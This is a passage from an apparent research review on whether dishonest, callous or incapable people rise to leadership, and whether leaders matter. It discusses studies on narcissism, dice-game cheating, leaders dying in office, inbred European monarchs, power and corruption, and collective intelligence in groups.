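The volunteers in Essex also took charge without anyone checking whether they would do it well, whereas a Swedish mayor has usually spent years among party colleagues who could have chosen somebody else. Modest screening can more than make up for a weak pool of volunteers. Suppose that volunteers are on average 0.2 SD worse than other people in the quality a job needs. If a party promotes the fifth of them who score highest on a measure that correlates at 0.5 with that quality, those it promotes will be on average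 about 0.5 SD better than other people.

Volunteering in Essex also took little effort, just one answer on a scale of 1 to 10 and two hours in a laboratory. A seat on a Swedish council takes up evenings for four years and pays little, which probably discourages people who merely like the idea of being in charge. A supreme ruler's job offers rewards that no council can match, and someone who takes it by force may not need anyone to select them, so the Swedish results are weak evidence about dictators.

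Better data could narrow these gaps. Other countries with conscription hold test scores that researchers could link to the careers of politicians, generals and company heads, and scores from an autocracy would be especially valuable. The records would need to include people who considered running but didn't, and people whom parties turned down, because researchers can only separate the effect of volunteering from the effect of screening if they have both. A large employer could also fill some real management jobs by lottery from everyone qualified, whether or not they had applied, and compare these managers' teams over several years with teams led by volunteers and by people promoted in the usual way.

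## Are those who rise less honest or more callous?

Most of the evidence on whether dishonest or callous people rise comes from questionnaires about those traits. These are much easier to fake than reasoning tests, where people can't pretend to know an answer. The Finnish conscripts' answers about their own dutifulness have the same weakness.

Psychologists study this mainly by measuring either dark traits, such as narcissism or psychopathy, or honesty-humility, a scale in the HEXACO personality questionnaire. The scale covers how sincere, fair and modest people are and how little they care about wealth and status. People with strong dark traits tend to score low on it.

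### Who wants to lead

People with less integrity are keener on promotion, and so are extraverts, according to VU Amsterdam's *Extraverted and lacking integrity* (2026), which summarises a study of students and working adults by the psychologists Bo Wang, Wendy Andrews and Reinout de Vries. Either trait was enough for high ambition, and having both added little. Introverts with more integrity were relatively unambitious. Ambitious people were more likely to hold senior roles, but there was weaker evidence that personality affects careers through ambition.

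Part of this result may follow from the definition of integrity. De Vries points out that people who score high on integrity usually care less about status, power and money. If a scale counts indifference to status as part of integrity, people who score high on it will tend to be less ambitious, even if they lie as often as everyone else. Separate results for sincerity and fairness would be more informative.

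The pattern also appears in politics. In *Too honest and humble to run for office?*, van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The table shows predicted answers for people at the two ends of the honesty-humility scale, after adjusting for age, sex, education, income and interest in politics.

| Answer | Lowest honesty-humility | Highest honesty-humility |
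|---|---|---|
| Has thought about running for office | 38% | 13% |
| Feels at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% |
| Says somebody asked them to run | 14% | 6% |
| Says they ran | 21% | 2% |

Few people score at either end of the seven-point scale. The middle half of respondents score between 4.5 and 6, and across that range the chance of having run for office falls by only about three percentage points. The survey also can't show whether party recruiters prefer less honest people or whether such people promote themselves more.

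More people said they had run (773) than said anyone had asked them to (599). Some may have run without being asked, but others may have lied about running, and people low in honesty might be more likely to do that. Van de Wardt and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which candidates for the Danish parliament rated themselves higher in honesty-humility than members of the public rated themselves. Danish parties may screen out dishonest volunteers, or candidates may describe themselves more carefully.

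Research on career interests gives weaker support to the idea that callous people seek power. For *Dark Triad Work Preferences* (2026), Du et al. gave 609 undergraduates a detailed questionnaire on dark traits and, two weeks later, another on the kinds of work that interested them. They used network analysis, which links two variables only if they are still related after controlling for all the others. Interest in influence, meaning leading and persuading people in business, politics and law, was the main bridge between the dark traits and the career interests. Holistic News' *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident* reports that narcissism and a cynical view of human nature were linked to an interest in influence, but meanness, the closest of these traits to callousness, was linked to an interest in technology and mechanical work.

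A larger study found that callous people were not consistently drawn to leadership. *Aversive Personality and RIASEC Dimensions* (de Hesselle, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2026) combined six samples with 8,409 people from Germany, the United States and Denmark. It measured the Dark Factor, a general tendency to put one's own interests first at other people's expense. People who scored high on it were more interested in managing and selling in Germany, but not in the United States. The Danish results, which drew on records of people's actual jobs, were mixed. In all three countries, high scorers were less drawn to social occupations such as teaching and nursing, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.50. Callous people may therefore be slightly more common in management partly because they avoid jobs that involve caring for others.

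### Who looks like a leader

Narcissists tend to make a good first impression on the people who choose leaders. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of dozens of earlier studies. It separated leader emergence, whether a person comes to hold or be seen as holding a leading position, from leader effectiveness, how well the person performs once there. In most studies of emergence, students held a discussion in a group without a leader, and researchers then asked who had led. Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, narcissism correlated with emergence at 0.16.

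Narcissistic leaders were, on average, about as effective as other leaders. Across 32 samples totaling 5,593 employed adults, the correlation between narcissism and effectiveness was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. That figure comes mainly from ratings by bosses, colleagues and subordinates. When leaders rated themselves, the correlation rose to 0.29. There were also signs that leaders with moderate narcissism were the most effective.

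The good impression narcissists make seems to wear off. Narcissism correlated with emergence as a leader at 0.18 among people who had known each other for less than a week, and at 0.09 among those who had known each other longer. Only five samples covered longer acquaintance, so the difference could be chance. But it fits a study by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, in which groups met over several weeks. Members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, and as hostile and arrogant by the last. So a Swedish party that watches its councillors for years before sending them to parliament should be harder to fool than an interview panel.

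Narcissists may owe their advantage to being outgoing, not to being self-important. Narcissism correlates with extraversion at 0.55, and extraversion correlates with emergence at 0.33. Allowing for extraversion, the standardised effect of narcissism on emergence is

(0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.03

which is practically nothing. A group that simply picks its most outgoing member will end up with more than its share of narcissists, even if nobody in it admires narcissism.

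Psychopathy is closer to what people fear in a leader. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with emerging as a leader and a weak negative one with being effective as a leader. They had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership (inspiring followers and helping them develop). Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and were rated slightly more effective. Women with these tendencies were no more likely to emerge as leaders and were rated less effective.

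Landay and colleagues conclude that concern about psychopathic bosses may be overblown. But in a summary for SPSP, a society of psychologists, Landay and Harms say that organisations are failing to screen out psychopathic men. They also explain that psychopathy among business leaders combines a lack of empathy with boldness, which can be attractive. Selectors may therefore be rewarding the boldness, and callousness alone may give no advantage.

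### What a correlation of 0.07 means

Suppose that callousness correlates with rank at 0.07, that both follow a bell curve, and that leaders are the top 1% in rank. Leaders would then average about 2.67 SD above everyone else in rank, and so about 0.19 SD (0.07 × 2.67) above them in callousness. If we count the most callous 2% of the population as callous, about 3% of leaders would qualify. Narcissism correlates with rank at 0.16, so under the same assumptions, if 2% of the population were narcissists, about 5% of leaders would be.

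A rise from 2% to 3% is real adverse selection, but 97 leaders in 100 still lack the trait. The earlier example of six promotions had a far larger rise, from 2% to 9%, with a multiplier of 1.3. Reaching 3% over six promotions requires a multiplier of only about 1.08.

This assumes that 0.07 describes a whole career, but the correlations for emergence mostly come from a single event, such as one group discussion. A small advantage at every promotion would add up. Suppose each promotion goes to one candidate in five and the trait correlates with success at 0.09, the figure for narcissists whom people have known for a week or more. Each round would multiply the ratio of people with the trait to people without it by about 1.3. After six rounds, about 10% of those at the top would have it.

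Cameron Anderson and three co-authors looked for such a lasting advantage in a 2020 study. They compared personality tests that people had taken as students with how much power those people held at work about 14 years later. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had gained no more power than others. They intimidated colleagues more, which helped them, but they were also less generous and cooperative, which held them back about as much. They had no advantage even in cut-throat workplaces.

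Because Anderson's team measured personality first, any effect of power on personality cannot explain what they found. But the study covered only 457 people, and in a sample of that size chance can easily move a correlation by 0.09 in either direction. The study is therefore good evidence against a large advantage, but it cannot rule out a correlation of 0.07. It also provides little evidence about the last few promotions, because few participants can have been near the top of a large organisation after 14 years.

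### Cheating at dice

Games in which people can cheat without being caught avoid some of the problems with questionnaires. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year university students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results. Students earned half a rupee per point. An honest student would score 147 on average and have about a 1% chance of reaching 173, but about 34% of the students reported 173 or more. A higher total makes it more likely that a student lied, though no single report proves it.

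Students who seemed to cheat were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Those who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to want one. Cheating had no clear relation to ability, so an entrance exam would not change the share of cheats who get in.

Hanna and Wang also tested whether the dice game predicts real misconduct. They gave it to 165 government nurses who had been subject to unannounced attendance checks over two years. Nurses who scored above the median were 7.1% more likely to be absent while being paid. Nurses' answers to direct questions about bribery did not predict their absences or their dice scores.

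In Denmark, which usually ranks as the least corrupt country in the world, a similar experiment had the opposite result. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues tested law, economics and political science students at the University of Copenhagen. The students guessed how a die would land, saw the roll, and then reported their guess. An honest student is right one time in six on average, so a student who claims to be right half the time has probably lied on 40% of the wrong guesses. Between 17% and 23% of students cheated practically every time, while 14% to 17% hardly cheated at all. Students who put public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others.

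Money seems to be part of the explanation. Danish government jobs pay less than private ones, and Barfort and colleagues found that students who cared a lot about pay cheated more and were less interested in public service. The reverse was true of generous students. When the students chose between jobs at hypothetical salaries, higher government pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. This supports Besley's argument that low pay can attract people who care about the work. In India, a government post may offer bribes as well as a salary, and Caselli and Morelli's model suggests this would attract dishonest candidates.

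Two countries are too few to establish that corruption explains the difference, but they do refute the idea that public office attracts dishonest people everywhere. The participants were also students choosing ordinary careers, not people competing for top positions. The Danish results may be more relevant to high office, because all of the country's deputy secretaries and about 40% of its members of parliament have degrees in one of the three subjects. But Denmark was also one of the five countries in van de Wardt and colleagues' survey, which found that less honest people were more likely to have considered running for election. The same country could therefore attract honest people to its civil service and less honest people to electoral politics.

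### Mayors who lied

Dishonesty may also help people keep power once they have it. In a study published in 2020, Katharina Janezic and Aina Gallego asked more than 800 Spanish mayors to toss a coin in private. Those who reported heads would receive a personalised report on the survey's results. More than two thirds reported heads, so over a third of those who tossed tails probably lied. Mayors from the two largest parties lied more than other mayors.

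Mayors who reported heads were also more likely to win re-election. Most of them had really tossed heads, so the difference in re-election rates between liars and honest mayors is probably larger than the difference Janezic and Gallego observed between mayors who reported heads and those who reported tails. This does not prove that lying wins votes, because mayors who badly wanted to stay in office may have both wanted the report more and campaigned harder. The study also does not show that mayors lie more than other Spaniards, because other Spaniards did not take the test.

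It is also unclear whether these mayors were dishonest before they took office. In the laboratory studies in *Cheating at the Top*, having a dominant personality explained cheating more consistently than being given power did.

### How common dark traits are

The number of malevolent leaders also depends on how common dark traits are in the general population. *What is malevolence?* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post that develops Althaus and Baumann's argument, collects the available estimates and puts psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder at 2% or more each.

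Psychopathy and narcissism are matters of degree with no natural cutoff, so estimates of how common they are depend heavily on where researchers set one. One review of 16 samples with 11,497 adults put psychopathy at 4.5%, but at 1.2% in samples that used a checklist which gives weight to criminal behaviour. In a survey of 43,093 American adults, 6.2% had narcissistic personality disorder if only one of their symptoms had to cause problems in their lives, and 1.0% if every symptom had to.

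The post also uses results from a website where more than two million people have taken a Dark Factor test. About 3% of them scored at least 4 out of 5. According to the post, a score that high would be concerning in anyone with significant influence over powerful AI. In a related set of more than 37,000 answers, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them.

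These people chose to take the test, as the post acknowledges, so they may not be typical. If people with high scores were twice as likely as others to visit the site, the true share in the population would be about 1.5%. If they were half as likely, it would be nearly 6%. A bigger sample would not help, because two million volunteers can be as unrepresentative as two thousand. Some people may also choose the darkest answers for fun, and even a few of them could make up much of a group as small as 3%. On the other hand, some people with high levels of dark traits will have hidden them.

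In the review of psychopathy, the share was higher, at 12.9%, among certain professional groups, which included managers and executives. That is hard to reconcile with the weak correlation of 0.07 that Landay and colleagues found, which would raise the share from 4.5% of the population to only about 6.5% of the top 1%. The professionals may have taken different tests from everyone else, or the people who agreed to take part may have been unusual.

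Even if few people have a dangerous level of some trait, a large group of people in a position to do great harm is likely to include at least one of them. If 2% of people have such a level, a random group of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one. If selection raises the share to 3%, the chance rises to 78%. In this example, the number of positions affects the risk more than the bias in filling them.

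### Hidden traits and missing leaders

All these estimates could be too low for the people who matter most, because clever people can fake their answers. Researchers can correct for random errors in a questionnaire, as Grijalva and colleagues did, but not for deliberate deception. If people who rise are better than others at hiding callousness, studies will understate the link between callousness and rank.

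Dice games make some kinds of pretence harder, but they measure petty cheating that carries no risk. A careful liar could report a few extra sixes and stay within ordinary luck. Someone else might refuse to cheat for a few rupees and still order a massacre. The games are therefore better evidence of honesty than of callousness.

Presidents and heads of large companies rarely take personality tests for researchers, and dictators never do, so psychologists have tried to judge them from a distance. Experts tend to rate American presidents as more narcissistic than the general public is, and some studies have judged chief executives' narcissism by how prominently their photographs appear in annual reports. Grijalva and colleagues caution that researchers who invent their own measures of both narcissism and success may bias those measures towards the result they expect. Knowing what a president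 did in office also makes it hard for experts to judge what that person was like at 25.

The most useful new evidence would come from large groups tested before their careers began, as the Finnish conscripts were. If an army also had conscripts play a dice game and asked them in confidence about the comrades they had lived with for months, the results would depend less on what people say about themselves. Researchers could then look up who sought office, who won it and who kept it. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.07 from zero takes about 1,600 people, but counting callous people at the very top takes far more. Among 100,000 conscripts, the 1,000 who rose highest would include about 20 people from the most callous 2% if callousness were unrelated to rising, and about 31 if the correlation were 0.07. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

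No army is likely to have tested enough future dictators. Researchers could instead collect accounts of eventual dictators and the rivals they defeated, all written before anyone knew who would win. Readers could then rate each person's cruelty and honesty without knowing who the person was. This would at least show whether men like Stalin were already crueller than the people they beat.

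## Does it matter who leads, and does power change people?

A bias in who rises to power does little harm if leaders don't affect what happens. Tolstoy thought that the events we name after great men would have happened without them. Comparing how countries fare under different leaders cannot show whether leaders matter, because events also affect who leads. American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom, for example, and coups are rarer when growth is high.

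### When leaders die in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied national leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents. These deaths don't depend on the state of the economy, so the timing of the change of leader is close to random. If growth then changes more than it usually does, the new leader is the likely reason.

They collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and looked at those who died in office. They excluded assassinations, because economic trouble may provoke them, and had usable growth figures for 57 of the other deaths. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before and after. Some of the differences were large. Growth in Mozambique averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

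Growth also varies a lot from one five-year period to the next when nobody dies. Jones and Olken therefore asked whether the changes around deaths were unusually large in either direction, and found that their variance (a measure of spread) was 31% higher than chance would produce. A short formula turns this into the effect of a leader:

*θ*² = (*J* − 1)*σ*² / *T*

where *θ* is the effect on yearly growth of a leader one SD better than average, *J* the actual variance divided by the variance expected by chance, *σ* the SD of yearly growth and *T* the number of years on each side of the death. With *J* at 1.31, *σ* at 6 percentage points and *T* at 5, *θ* comes to about 1.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer. The formula assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's. If successive leaders tend to be alike, the true effect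 is larger.

The evidence is fairly strong but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, changes this large would turn up about 6% of the time by one of Jones and Olken's tests and about 2% of the time by another. The average change was almost exactly zero, so successors were not systematically better or worse than the leaders who died. The study therefore supports the idea that leaders differ, but not that the worst people rise to power.

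The effect was larger in autocracies, at about 2.1 points a year across 29 deaths. Jones and Olken could not detect an effect across the 22 deaths in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties. These groups are small, so the study could have missed a modest effect in democracies. But the result for autocracies counts against the simplest reading of selectorate theory, in which a new leader who faces the same rules should adopt much the same policies.

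### How much credit one leader deserves

Although leaders matter in general, luck makes it hard to tell which ones were good for growth. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated leaders' effects on growth with a method that researchers use to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. In their simulations, chance moves a country's growth by about 5 percentage points in a typical year. Over six years in office, good and bad years partly cancel out, but chance still moves average annual growth by about 2 points (5/√6), more than the 1.5 points by which leaders typically differ.

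Average growth in office is therefore a very poor guide to a leader's contribution. In the simulations, it differed from the leader's true effect by an average of 3.2 points, with large errors given extra weight. Assuming that all leaders were equally good gave an average error of only 1.5 points. Easterly and Pennings' own method, which adjusts each leader's record for luck and for the country's growth under other leaders, still had an average error of 1.3 points.

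Of about 650 real leaders assessed with this method, only about 45 had an effect that could be distinguished from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana had the largest positive effect. Raoul Cédras, a general who overthrew Haiti's elected president and brought on foreign sanctions, had the most negative. Several leaders famous for economic success or failure had no distinguishable effect. Admirers of an autocrat whose country grew fast may be giving him credit for luck, or for advantages the country would have had under any leader.

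Easterly and Pennings also cast doubt on the contrast between autocracies and democracies. An early draft, *Shrinking dictators*, estimated that leaders' effects on growth varied at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. The 2020 version found more variation among autocrats, but growth in autocracies is so erratic that individual autocrats were no easier to identify as good or bad than democratic leaders. The published version, *Leader value added* (2025), says autocrats are "not much more likely" to stand out.

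A third method does support the contrast. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reasoned that if leaders matter, years under the same leader should resemble each other more than years grouped arbitrarily. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders, keeping each leader's length of tenure, and found that the real order explained growth better than the shuffled ones, especially in autocracies. They also found that American governors affect crime and public spending but not overall prosperity. They found no evidence that mayors have such effects, and little that chief executives affect company performance. Choosing the wrong person may matter less in those jobs, or the results may be too noisy to detect the harm.

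### Inbred monarchs

None of these studies measured what the leaders were like. *History's Masters*, by Ottinger and Voigtländer, did so for European monarchs between about 990 and 1800. It builds on the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who read the standard histories in the early twentieth century and rated rulers' intellects as high, low or in between. He also rated how well their states had done, from finances and trade to law and order. Across 339 reigns in 13 states, a ruler one standard deviation more able was associated with state performance 0.62 standard deviations better.

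That correlation could mislead, since historians may call a king clever because his country prospered. Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding to get around this problem, because they needed something that changed a ruler's ability but had no other connection with the fate of the state. Monarchs mostly inherited their thrones whether or not they were fit to rule. Their families often married relatives, not knowing that this tends to lower children's intelligence. Inbreeding therefore gave some states less able rulers more or less at random.

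Geneticists measure inbreeding by the chance that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. The chance is 6.25% for the child of first cousins, 12.5% for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for the child of a brother and sister. For Charles II of Spain, who became king in 1665, it was 25.4%. His parents were uncle and niece, and their ancestors had been marrying each other for generations. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. For Charles III, who took the throne in 1759, it was only 3.9%, and Spain flourished under him.

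Family trees were available for 238 of the reigns. A ruler one SD more inbred was on average 0.31 SD less able, and the state did 0.25 SD worse. If inbreeding harmed states only by making rulers less able, one SD more ability raised state performance by about 0.8 SD (0.25/0.31). By the same calculation, it led to 16% more territory and 14% more people living in the state's cities by the end of a reign. Abler monarchs fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles.

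### Testing the monarch study's assumptions

Woods's ratings are a weak point. Ottinger and Voigtländer had research assistants rate the same rulers from encyclopaedias, and *Supplement to History's Masters* reports that the two sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.5. The main assistant reached the opposite verdict from Woods on 20 of 171 rulers. But errors in his ratings probably did not create the finding that more inbred rulers performed worse. Woods believed that intermarriage among royal families produced superior rulers, so any bias from this belief would have raised inbred rulers' ratings. More inbred rulers also did worse on changes in territory and city population, which don't depend on his opinion.

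Inbreeding might also go with bad results if royal families in trouble married cousins to keep their lands, because the next monarch would then have inherited both the inbreeding and the trouble. To check, Ottinger and Voigtländer set aside the inbreeding that came from the parents' own close relationship and used only the part from further back in the family tree. The estimated effect of ability hardly changed.

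The evidence that intelligence was what mattered is weaker, because more inbred rulers also seem to have been less emotionally stable. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that about three quarters of the harm from inbreeding came through lower intelligence, but they call that analysis exploratory, and it relies on the few adjectives Woods used to describe each ruler's temperament.

The harm came mainly from the most inbred 30% of rulers, so the study is good evidence that an incapable ruler damages a state, but weaker evidence that a brilliant ruler does much better than a competent one. A larger territory also doesn't necessarily mean a better life for the people in it, especially those who were recently conquered.

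### Where parliaments limited the monarch

Ottinger and Voigtländer then compared monarchs whose authority was substantially limited, usually by a parliament, with those whose authority was not. Among unconstrained monarchs, one standard deviation of ability added about 14% to the state's territory and 16% to its city population. Among constrained monarchs, the estimated effect was slightly negative and could easily have been zero. In England, for example, able monarchs coincided with state success before 1600, but not afterwards, when Parliament grew stronger.

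This finding bears most directly on concentrated power, but it is also the least secure part of the study. Only about 16 reigns, roughly one in twenty, count as constrained. Taken literally, the estimates imply that constrained monarchs gained more territory the more inbred they were, which is probably a fluke of such a small group. In the simple correlations, which cover more reigns, monarchs' ability was correlated with city population growth at least as strongly under constrained monarchs as under unconstrained ones. Parliaments also grew strongest in north-western Europe, which differed from the rest of the continent in many other ways that could explain the finding.

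Ottinger and Voigtländer got a similar result when they measured constraint by how often parliaments met, and Jones and Olken found the same pattern in modern countries, using a different method and a different measure of success. Each result is shaky alone, but it is unlikely that both are wrong in the same direction.

If the pattern is real, the case for limiting power depends on how well a country chooses its rulers, because limits block good policies as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken point out that a democracy might have stopped Machel, but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping, whose reforms made China much richer. Suppose half of all rulers would leave a country 10% richer, half would leave it 10% poorer, and a parliament would cancel both effects. The parliament would prevent the bad reigns without making the country poorer on average. If three in four rulers were good, the same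 parliament would deprive the country of an average gain of 5%. It might still be worthwhile if a bad ruler could do irreversible damage.

### Power assigned at random

Even a well-chosen ruler may get worse in office, as Acton's remark about power suggests. If rulers deteriorate, growth should pick up more when a ruler dies after decades in power than when a newcomer dies. Jones and Olken found no such pattern, even among autocrats. But growth is a poor measure of honesty, and experience may make up for some decline in character.

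Experiments can test the idea more directly, because researchers can assign power at random. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues had leaders divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose an option that paid them more but left the group as a whole with less. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders took that option more often when they had more followers and when they had more choices. In the second, with 240 people, leaders who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but power corrupted them too over time. Leaders with a lot of power and high testosterone behaved worst.

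These results partly support Acton. But leaders with more power also had more to gain from behaving badly, so they may have taken more without any change in character. If power does change character, leaders should keep behaving worse after they lose power. A researcher could test this by having everyone play an ordinary game as equals afterwards.

Another view is that power brings out the values people already have. For *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues asked people how important it was to them to be caring, fair and generous. Some then wrote about a time when they had held power, and others about an ordinary day. Everyone could take up to 10 points from a shared pool. Taking more improved their own chance of winning a prize but risked emptying the pool for everybody. People who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their values.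 Among those who had written about power, the people who cared least about these traits took about 7.5 points, and those who cared most took about 5.5. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern.

The two studies disagree about whether good character protects people from the effects of power. Leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' study actually controlled other people's money for many rounds, while students in DeCelles and colleagues' study only remembered having power. The first study is closer to holding office, though still very far from running a country.

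Neither result has been replicated in a large independent study. Bendahan and colleagues found that power increased corruption in both of their experiments, but their results about honesty and testosterone come only from the second. *Many Labs 3* (2016), in which researchers at 20 universities repeated well-known experiments on about 3,000 people, tested the kind of writing exercise that DeCelles and colleagues used. It did not reproduce an earlier finding that people who have just written about having power are worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. DeCelles and colleagues measured something else, so this does not refute their result, but it is a reason to wait for a repeat of their experiment before relying on it.

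The most famous experiment on power is among the least reliable. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and he ended the experiment after six days because of the guards' cruelty. Recordings later revealed that the organisers had urged guards to be tough. When the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a mock prison for the BBC without such urging, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

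Selection may also have affected the results of the Stanford prison experiment. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007) advertised for volunteers for a psychological study in two newspaper advertisements, one of which added the words "of prison life". People who answered that one were more aggressive, more Machiavellian and less empathetic. Randomly assigning volunteers to be guards or prisoners makes the two groups comparable with each other, but not typical of people in general.

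### Separating selection from the effect of office

Suppose that 20 of a country's 100 mayors take bribes. If all 20 were dishonest before they took office, a background check that caught half of the dishonest candidates would cut the number to about 11, assuming their replacements came from the same pool and passed the same check. A one-term limit would not reduce bribery, because the next mayors would be just as dishonest. If instead everyone starts out honest and a fifth turn corrupt in their second term, the background check would catch nobody and the one-term limit would prevent all of the bribery.

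DeCelles and colleagues' results suggest that power corrupts only people who care little about being moral. If so, screening candidates could reduce misconduct even though holding power causes it. But screeners would have to predict how people will behave with power they have never had, and they could learn little from a clean record in a junior post.

Close elections can help tell these cases apart in real politics. Candidates who barely win should be much like those who barely lose, so if they behave differently later, office is the likely cause. Fisman, Schulz and Vig's *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014) compared the declared wealth of winners and runners-up in Indian state elections. The winners' wealth grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster, and most of the difference came from those who became ministers. This is good evidence that office makes politicians richer, but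 it does not establish whether winning made them less honest or only gave them opportunities that the losers would also have taken.

A better study would have candidates and members of the public play a dice game before an election, and have narrow winners and losers play it again several years later. Testing the winners again after they left office would show whether any change lasted.

Such a study would have to be large or use a sensitive test. Suppose each person tossed a single coin, as the Spanish mayors did, and holding office raised the share who lie after tossing tails from 30% to 40%. Reports of heads would rise only from 65% to 70%, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,400 narrow winners and as many narrow losers. Asking each person to report dozens of die rolls would reduce the number needed. Even then, the results would apply only to mayors and legislators,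 who answer to courts and voters. Nobody can randomly assign people to absolute power, so evidence on its effects will have to come from history.

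## Do more intelligent people and groups decide better?

More capable European monarchs seem to have left their states in better condition, but many of them could make decisions alone. Today, cabinets, boards and committees make most institutional decisions. Condorcet's theorem deals only with their members' votes, but these groups also have to talk, divide up work and reach agreement, and intelligent people may do these things badly.

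### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and general intelligence is the name for whatever the tests have in common. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave the groups tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, a statistical summary of what the scores share, accounted for 43% of the variation in their first study and 44% in their second. The figure for individual intelligence tests is usually between 30% and 50%.

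In the first study, a group's score on this factor correlated at 0.52 with how well it later played draughts against a computer. Across both studies, the factor correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher (0.23), mainly because women were better at reading the photographs.

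The correlation of 0.15 understates what more intelligent members could add, because random assignment mixes people of different ability, so groups differ from each other less than individuals do. If individual IQs have an SD of 15, the average IQs of random groups of three have an SD of about 8.7 (15/√3). Raising every member's IQ by 15 points would raise the group's average by about 1.7 of these SDs. That would go with a rise of about 0.26 SD in the group's score, which is still a small effect for such a large change in ability.

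*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) later pooled 22 of the same research team's studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor. How well members worked together predicted it best, followed by their individual skill.

In *g versus c* (2021), Rowe, Hattie and Hester found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor every time they tried, but that every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three of those independent studies, with 312 people. They concluded that members' average IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups, which implies a correlation of about 0.9 instead of 0.15. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women made a clear difference.

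Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and found that the general factor explained little of how groups did on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had not tried, which could make scores on unrelated tasks correlate. If one group in ten makes no effort and scores 2 SDs lower on two otherwise unrelated tasks, the scores will correlate at about 0.26, compared with an average correlation between tasks of 0.28 in the first 2010 study. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data do not support this explanation and that Crede and Howardson had misread some of the evidence.

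Much of the dispute may stem from the choice of tasks. Planning a shopping trip or typing out a difficult text depends on coordination, and both critics and supporters of Bates and Gupta would expect reasoning ability to matter more for logic puzzles. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) used only problems with one right answer. It tested 210 Australian students, first alone and then in 105 pairs. Members' average intelligence correlated with the pair's results at 0.65. Equal turn-taking made no difference, but skill at reading emotions still helped somewhat.

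The design made a strong correlation likely. One of the three joint tests was a second version of the puzzle test used to measure individual intelligence, and on the other two, both partners answered each question alone before discussing it. Pairs beat individuals. On a set of trick arithmetic questions, for example, individuals averaged 48% and pairs 70%. But a pair could do this just by adopting the better partner's answer, which takes no group ability beyond recognising who is right.

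That recognition is not automatic, because confidence also affects whose answer a pair adopts. Members' confidence predicted the pair's results about as well as their intelligence did. Once Blanchard and colleagues controlled for individual confidence, members' intelligence was unrelated to how sure the pair felt about its answers. An outsider would therefore learn little about committee members' ability from how sure the committee sounds.

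Evidence from real work is closer to the middle of the range. Rowe, Hattie and Hester combined three earlier reviews of research on teams and found a correlation of 0.28 between members' average IQ and team performance. In Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), *High-performing teams*, 85 students took tests alone and in 29 groups. Both the individual and the group scores correlated with marks for group assignments at between 0.40 and 0.47, and the group scores fitted two factors better than one. Woolley's own team now also reports more than one factor. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed 22 studies with the same number of groups as in 2021 and found separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning underneath the general one.

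So a committee probably benefits from able members, and by more than the 2010 study suggested. Researchers have not settled whether groups also have a general ability of their own, and an organisation would be unwise to hire or promote whole teams based on a test for it.

### Keeping an agreement

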